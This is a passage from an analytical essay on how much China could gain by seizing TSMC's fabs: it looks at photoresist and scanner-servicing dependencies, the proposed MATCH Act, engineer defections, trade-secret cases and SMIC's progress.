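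TSMC's own trouble with photoresist in January 2019 may be more instructive. A supplier had delivered a batch with a wrongly treated component, which produced an unwanted polymer. TSMC noticed the problem when wafer yields fell at one of its fabs in Tainan. It had to scrap many wafers, and estimated that this would cut its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million, or about 7.5 percent of its forecast. It expected to make up most of the loss in the following quarter.

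One bad batch of photoresist, at a fab that wasn't running TSMC's newest process, cost half a billion dollars, even though TSMC had all its inspection tools and staff and could get good photoresist to replace the bad. An occupier trying out a Chinese substitute would run the same risk with each new batch, even if the substitute didn't fail outright.

China has made little progress on photoresist. Chinese suppliers held less than 1 percent of the market for immersion photoresist in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. In late 2025, during a quarrel over Taiwan, there were unconfirmed reports that Japan had stopped shipping photoresist to China. In January 2026, China opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit films. These disputes show that both governments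 see chip chemicals as a weapon, but a pricing investigation is not evidence of how long a Chinese fab could run without Japanese photoresist.

### Design software

In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the three main suppliers of EDA software that they needed licences to sell to China. Synopsys stopped taking new orders there and withdrew its financial forecast. Washington dropped the requirement in early July.

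No Chinese fab reported lower output, which is unsurprising because the fabs already had their masks. Designers could keep using much of the software they had already installed. Because a complex chip takes a year or more to design, six weeks was too short to show what a lasting ban would do.

How the restriction ended may matter more for a captured fab than anything that happened while it was in force. Washington lifted it as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to release supplies of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many other products. Yadav and Reason doubt that governments could sustain sanctions on a China that held Taiwan. The truce is better evidence for their view than the countries that stayed out of the sanctions on Russia, because the United States controlled an input that China couldn't replace and still traded the restriction away within weeks. An invasion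 would harden attitudes, but it would also give Beijing more to bargain with.

### The fight over immersion scanners

The most useful experiment would be to stop servicing a large number of immersion scanners and count how many still worked a year later. Congress is now considering a similar halt to servicing.

China's fabs have an estimated 343 of these machines, including 270 ASML scanners that can make 7-nanometre chips, according to Shilov (2026) in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would ban the sale of new ones to China and restrict the servicing of those already there. As introduced in April, the bill defines servicing to include almost anything a toolmaker might do after a sale, in person or remotely, even training and "process adjustments". Allied governments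 would have 150 days to require licences for this work at the listed Chinese fabs, and to refuse them. Washington could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, before imposing the rules itself.

The MATCH Act had not passed by 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 36 votes to 8 in April, and its supporters now want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the group includes the MATCH Act and that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed.

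Faisal also reports that negotiators have softened the servicing terms, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. How much softer the terms are in practice depends on how often Washington approves applications. The April text also used a licensing system, but it required officials to refuse applications.

The allies object strongly to the bill. The Dutch government calls its reach over ASML unacceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise it with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The Dutch government is objecting in peacetime, with a lot of money at stake, and its ministers would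 probably take a different view of machines that China had seized by force. Still, its resistance suggests that an embargo on a captured fab would need some negotiation, and that the first weeks might be disorganized.

The April text was evidently written with SMIC and Huawei in mind, and it would only partly cover a captured fab. If a Chinese company ran a TSMC fab in Taiwan, the fab would count as a "covered facility", so the bill would ban exports of allied equipment and parts to it. But the licensing rule for servicing by allied companies applies only to covered facilities in a "country of concern", such as China, and American export rules list Taiwan separately. Washington could close that gap quickly after an invasion.

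Supporters of a ban disagree about how fast it would work. CNAS estimated that China's scanners would degrade significantly within a year. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026), an endorsement by a lobbying group, says that ending servicing could make Huawei's fleet obsolete "within a few years". Both organisations want the ban, yet neither predicts a collapse within weeks. If they are even roughly right, the immersion scanners in a captured fab could do useful work for many months after ASML left.

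China could not quickly replace the machines once they wore out. Its first maker of immersion scanners plans to make about five this year and roughly 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. At 20 a year, replacing 343 machines would take about 17 years, even if the Chinese ones were as good.

Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, thinks Washington doesn't need to wait for Congress. He argues that China's own scanners are not ready for production, that continued servicing by American and allied companies speeds up China's progress, and that existing American export rules already offer a response. If servicing matters as much as he thinks, withholding it would also hurt a captured fab, which strengthens the case that Liu and Sacks make. But using this leverage now would weaken it later. Chinese engineers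 would have to learn to maintain immersion scanners alone, and after a few years of practice they would be much better prepared to look after TSMC's. (A pseudonymous lithography engineer, @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, goes further and says that abandoned scanners would teach China to build its own.)

### How a captured fab would differ

In most respects these companies had it easier than an occupier would. They operated in peacetime, with reliable power and their own staff, and each lost only some of its suppliers. YMTC could deal with its missing American tools one at a time while everything else stayed the same. In a captured fab, photoresist, spare parts and the toolmakers' advice would all run short at once. If engineers changed the photoresist and fitted a substitute part to an etcher in the same month, and the yield then dropped, they would struggle to tell which change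 had caused the drop.

Jinhua's case also gives some support to Breckenfeld's view that the workforce matters most. Jinhua was the only one of these companies to lose the people who knew its process, and the only one whose production stopped. This evidence is limited, because Jinhua was also the only one without a working production line.

That second difference favours the occupier, because the American controls did the most damage to companies that were trying to build or expand, which need new machines and months of help from the people who make them. TSMC's lines already work, at yields SMIC has never matched. An occupier that ran them without expanding or upgrading them would need far less from abroad than Jinhua did. It could also bring immersion photoresist and spare parts from the mainland, though sending scanner parts to Taiwan would leave fewer for SMIC.

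These cases don't show how EUV machines would fare. Jinhua, YMTC and SMIC had none in production. Samsung was starting to use them in 2019, but ASML kept servicing them throughout the dispute with Japan. Mainland China has no stock of EUV parts to draw on, and no fab anywhere is known to have run these machines for long without ASML's help. Bloomberg's unnamed sources are still the only evidence of how long the lines that make TSMC's most valuable chips would keep running.

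## What China has gained from hired engineers, copied secrets and foreign machines

If Bloomberg's sources are right, TSMC's EUV lines would stop soon after ASML left. China would still have TSMC's engineers, its files and perhaps a hundred EUV machines, and could use them at SMIC and at Chinese toolmakers. Chinese companies have been hiring TSMC's people since 2000, so there is plenty of evidence about what China could gain this way.

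### Engineers who moved

Liang Mong-song spent 17 years at TSMC, where he worked on one new process after another. He left in 2009, after the company passed him over for promotion, and became a research chief at Samsung in July 2011. Samsung was making 28-nanometre chips and struggling to develop 20-nanometre ones. Liang urged it to go straight to 14 nanometres. Samsung started mass production about half a year before TSMC had its equivalent ready, and won part of Apple's order for the iPhone 6s processor. Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* credits Liang for this.

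TSMC sued Liang. In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). Some press reports went further, including 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple’s A9 chip business*, which said the court had found, from experts' comparison of the two companies' processes, that he gave Samsung the secrets. The resemblance is some evidence that he did, but he may not have needed to take any documents. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Alum Ryang Myeong-sung Breaks Through US Semiconductor Regulations* quotes a former TSMC lawyer who remembered him as systematic, with an excellent memory.

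SMIC hired Liang in 2017, when its most advanced chips were 28-nanometre, a generation TSMC had first sold in 2011. SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019. In December 2020 Liang wrote to SMIC's board that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken the company through five generations in about three years, and had finished developing a 7-nanometre process. He was threatening to resign at the time, so he had reason to present his record favourably, but outside analysts found a chip made with the 7-nanometre process in 2022. Liang stayed, and SETN's *梁孟松低調神隱4年？* (2026) reports that he is still co-chief executive.

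In the same letter, Liang said that work on 5- and 3-nanometre processes had begun and that full development could start once EUV machines arrived. SMIC never received them and has had to make its 5-nanometre-class chips by multi-patterning.

Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), a start-up in Wuhan, also hired from TSMC but failed. It planned to spend billions of dollars on an advanced fab, and in 2019 it recruited Chiang Shang-yi, Liang's old boss and TSMC's former research chief, to run it. According to press reports, HSMC and a sister company together hired more than 100 TSMC engineers and managers. Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020) reports that HSMC ran out of cash before production began. Chiang resigned after less than a year.

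When Liang arrived, Samsung and SMIC already had working fabs, thousands of engineers and steady funding, and both could buy almost any machine they wanted (except that SMIC couldn't buy EUV machines). HSMC had the experts but almost nothing else. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), Chiang said that his researchers at TSMC did nothing special, but made no major mistakes while their rivals did. If senior engineers contribute by preventing such mistakes, they can greatly help a company that is about to choose between two expensive routes, but do little for one that can't pay for either. TSMC similarly argued in court that even if Liang had leaked nothing, he could have saved Samsung time by telling it which direction to take.

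SMIC today is much more like Samsung when Liang joined it than like HSMC, so it could probably make good use of TSMC's engineers. It is harder to say how much they would speed up SMIC's progress, because Samsung was also spending heavily and had licensed technology from IBM, and nobody can separate Liang's contribution from those advantages.

Engineers below Liang's rank have been moving too. *Star Hostage*, a 2025 China Brief article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, searched profiles on MaiMai, a Chinese site similar to LinkedIn, and found dozens of former TSMC staff at Huawei, working in lithography, etching, yield and research. Others had gone to YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and the toolmaker AMEC. But many of these people came from TSMC's mainland plants in Shanghai and Nanjing, and the more advanced of the two, Nanjing, opened in 2018 with a 16-nanometre process.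 The survey doesn't show what their new employers learned from them. China evidently has a fair number of people who know how TSMC runs an older line. It has far fewer who have worked on the newest lines, whose engineers live in Taiwan.

### Whether captured engineers would do the same

Liang and Chiang both chose to go, so their moves are weak evidence of how engineers would behave under military occupation. Samsung reportedly offered Liang as much for three years' work as TSMC had paid him for ten. Chiang joined SMIC's board in 2016 because its chief executive was a friend from his home town.

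Chiang's second spell at SMIC shows that China can also waste the skills of an expert who joins willingly. He became vice-chairman on 15 December 2020, and the US government blacklisted the company three days later. In the oral history, he said the Chinese government had a lot of influence over the company and "they didn't trust me", because he was Taiwanese and an American citizen. He left after about a year and called joining one of the foolish things he had done. Officials who were wary of a volunteer would be even warier of engineers held against their will.

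In October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 German specialists east, most of whom had no choice. It kept many of the rocket engineers on an island, where it gave them problems to solve and collected their reports, but it kept them away from its own main designs. It sent them home in the 1950s. The engineers helped most by explaining the V-2, which Germany had already built, and contributed much less to later rockets.

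TSMC's engineers might be useful in the same limited way. They could explain TSMC's working processes to people at SMIC who knew enough to check the answers. They would help less with the next generation of chips, which they haven't developed yet and would have little reason to develop for China.

Advanced packaging is one skill they could teach without EUV machines. It joins processors to memory on a slice of silicon to shorten the distance signals travel, and today's AI chips depend on it. Chiang started TSMC's programme after returning to the company in 2009. He asked for 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment, and had a working technology about a year later. His team made the silicon slice with technology three generations old. Since packaging is one of the bottlenecks that Fedasiuk and Torres list, a few hundred cooperative people might help China get more out of the chips SMIC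 can already make.

### Copied documents

Courts have examined one large transfer of TSMC's secrets to China. Richard Chang (Zhang Rujing), a former senior TSMC employee, founded SMIC in 2000 and brought a group of TSMC engineers with him. TSMC sued in 2003 for patent infringement and theft of trade secrets, and SMIC settled for $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006, saying SMIC had broken the settlement and was still using TSMC's secrets. In 2009 a California jury found for TSMC, and SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC some of its shares.

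The copying helped SMIC get started quickly, but it didn't keep it close to TSMC. By 2017, when Liang arrived, TSMC was making 10-nanometre chips, two generations ahead of SMIC, and had long since moved beyond the processes covered by the stolen secrets.

Taiwan's latest case has not yet been proved. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, surnamed Chen, for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents about processes and materials. According to Liu Yung-yun's *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft*, prosecutors say that between May 2023 and February 2024 Chen and a Chinese national called Ding Xiaohu planned a company in China that would analyse chip materials and recruit Taiwanese engineers. Chen allegedly copied the documents to show Chinese investors what he knew. TechSoda's *Ex-TSMC Manager Indicted for Stealing 21 Trade Secrets for China* adds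 that prosecutors consider Ding an intelligence operative. Ding died in detention, and prosecutors dropped the case against him. They are seeking a seven-year sentence for Chen.

Even by prosecutors' account, China got nothing from these documents, because TSMC recovered all the copies before anyone could use them there. The case is evidence of what Chinese investors might pay for. So is the indictment the following month of a former engineer at Nanya, a Taiwanese memory maker, who allegedly filmed confidential information to get a well-paid job in China (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026)). The accused in both cases seem to have wanted the secrets as credentials, expecting to go along with the documents and explain them.

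Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that a Taiwanese court convicted several people in April 2026 of taking TSMC's secrets, though they can appeal. The beneficiary was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker and TSMC supplier that wanted its etching machines to qualify for TSMC's newest process. Chinese toolmakers could use the same kind of information, because a toolmaker outside a leading fab otherwise has to guess what its machines will need to do next.

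TSMC stores its most sensitive data in Taiwan and sends it to its Nanjing plant over a dedicated encrypted line, in a form that works only once, according to the book extract in Fortune. An occupier in Taiwan would capture the servers that hold this data. Unless TSMC wiped or locked them first, the occupier would gain the whole archive of a company that measures every wafer, which is far more than 21 documents.

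SMIC couldn't immediately use much of the newest material, because TSMC wrote its 3- and 2-nanometre recipes for EUV machines. The older files might be worth more. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, from 2018, used only immersion scanners, the type SMIC depends on. Analysts who examined SMIC's 7-nanometre chip thought it looked like a close copy of TSMC's, so SMIC probably knows the main structures already. But it lacks good yields, and TSMC's archive would hold years of records of what went wrong on such lines and how engineers fixed it, which an embargo couldn't take back.

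### Taking machines apart

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, partly by taking apart older ASML machines and studying the components. The prototype was finished in early 2025 but had not produced any working chips. The Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028, but The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that most industry experts thought a fully functional machine could take a decade. Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* described the prototype as cobbled together from disparate parts and unfit for manufacturing.

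In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML said this was impossible because it knew the location of all 340 it had made, including 26 that customers no longer used, and none was in China. The US government has published no evidence. Some people who had seen the claim told The Economist that it was "unverified" but "not unfounded", and some experts thought components might have reached China.

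If China had an EUV machine, Gilli and colleagues argue, it could learn a good deal about the components and some of the reasoning behind the design. The hard part of building one, they say, is getting each component to work while all the others give off heat, vibration and contamination. ASML and its roughly 5,000 suppliers learned to do this through decades of testing and failure. Much of the knowledge isn't written down, and no single person has all of it, so China couldn't get it by dismantling a machine or recruiting a few engineers.

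This argument, like Miller's point about reliability, is mainly about copying. Gilli and colleagues also make an argument about upkeep. ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs, and each trains for nearly a year before working on a machine alone. One reportedly caught a coming failure by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose, the kind of skill a fab loses when the engineer leaves.

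China's record with immersion scanners is the best evidence that having a machine isn't enough to learn how to build it. Chinese fabs own hundreds of immersion scanners made by ASML, but China's toolmakers still haven't matched the immersion machines of the late 2000s.

@lithos_graphein, the lithography engineer behind the site LithoWar, attributes this to ASML's servicing of the scanners. As long as it continues, Chinese engineers can't do as they like with the machines or see the data each one produces about itself, which ASML uses to improve its designs. If the proposed MATCH Act made ASML stop servicing the scanners, he argues, China's toolmakers could take about 350 of them apart and get the data, and could then build their own. But he thinks forecasts of a Chinese equivalent to the restricted scanners by 2030 are wrong, and that China's past attempts failed because it treated lithography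 like any other machinery.

He is campaigning against the bill, but he says he has 30 years' experience, and his account of the data is plausible. He is less convincing on whether Chinese engineers could read it, because fabs can't see the data today and may still be unable to read it after ASML's staff leave. Some of it may be useful, though. TechSpot reports that SMIC has upgraded older ASML scanners with refurbished modules and performance data from the second-hand market, which made the machines last longer and improved yields slightly.

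LithoWar discusses immersion scanners and Gilli and colleagues mostly discuss EUV, so both could be right. Neither suggests that capturing TSMC would be a short cut to building lithography machines. China could learn little from TSMC's immersion scanners that it couldn't learn from the 350 already on the mainland. It could learn much more from TSMC's EUV machines, because it has no confirmed complete one, and a hundred of them would be nearly a third of all ASML has ever made. Engineers could dismantle some and compare them with others still running. A remote shutdown would prevent the comparison but not the dismantling. The engineers would learn most about components such as the light source and the mirrors, and would then face the integration problem that Gilli and colleagues describe.

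### What China can already do

Capturing TSMC would be worth only what it added to the progress China would make anyway. The usual measure of that progress is how long SMIC takes to reach each chip generation after TSMC does.

| Generation | TSMC in volume production | SMIC in production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | Late 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021–22 | 3 to 4 years |
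| 5 nm | 2020 | Late 2025 | Over 5 years |
| 3 nm | 2022 | None known | |
| 2 nm | Late 2025 | None known | |

The table makes SMIC look closer to TSMC than it is, because SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process packs transistors less tightly than TSMC's. Chiang warns against trusting the labels even between leading companies, saying that TSMC's 10-nanometre chips had dimensions closer to Intel's 14-nanometre ones. Still, SMIC roughly kept pace with TSMC down to 7 nanometres and then fell back, as one would expect of a company with capable engineers but no EUV machines, a limit that more engineers wouldn't remove.

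China's toolmakers are further behind. Gilli and colleagues say that even their first immersion scanners are still in development. But past forecasts of their progress have been too pessimistic. CSET's *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns*, written after the Dutch government stopped an EUV shipment in 2019, said there was little chance of a Chinese EUV machine in the foreseeable future and that any Chinese firm would have to start from scratch. China now has a working prototype, though not yet a machine for making chips, and the experts who talk of a decade concede that it has moved faster than they expected.

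TSMC's know-how becomes less valuable to China as China catches up, as long as TSMC doesn't pull further ahead. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if China needed ten years to reach TSMC's present level on its own and six with TSMC's people and files, capturing them would save four years. If China needed only six years on its own and four with TSMC's help, capture would save two.

Captured machines may not lose value to China at first, because with more trained maintenance engineers and local spare parts it could keep them running for longer, even if it could not yet build them in quantity. They would be worth most after China had learned to maintain them and before it could make plenty of its own. That period has probably begun for etching and deposition tools. It may be starting now for immersion scanners, since Chinese fabs already run hundreds of them while Chinese factories make only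 a handful. It hasn't begun for EUV machines, and by the time China can make the mirrors and light sources needed to keep TSMC's running, it may be close to building its own.
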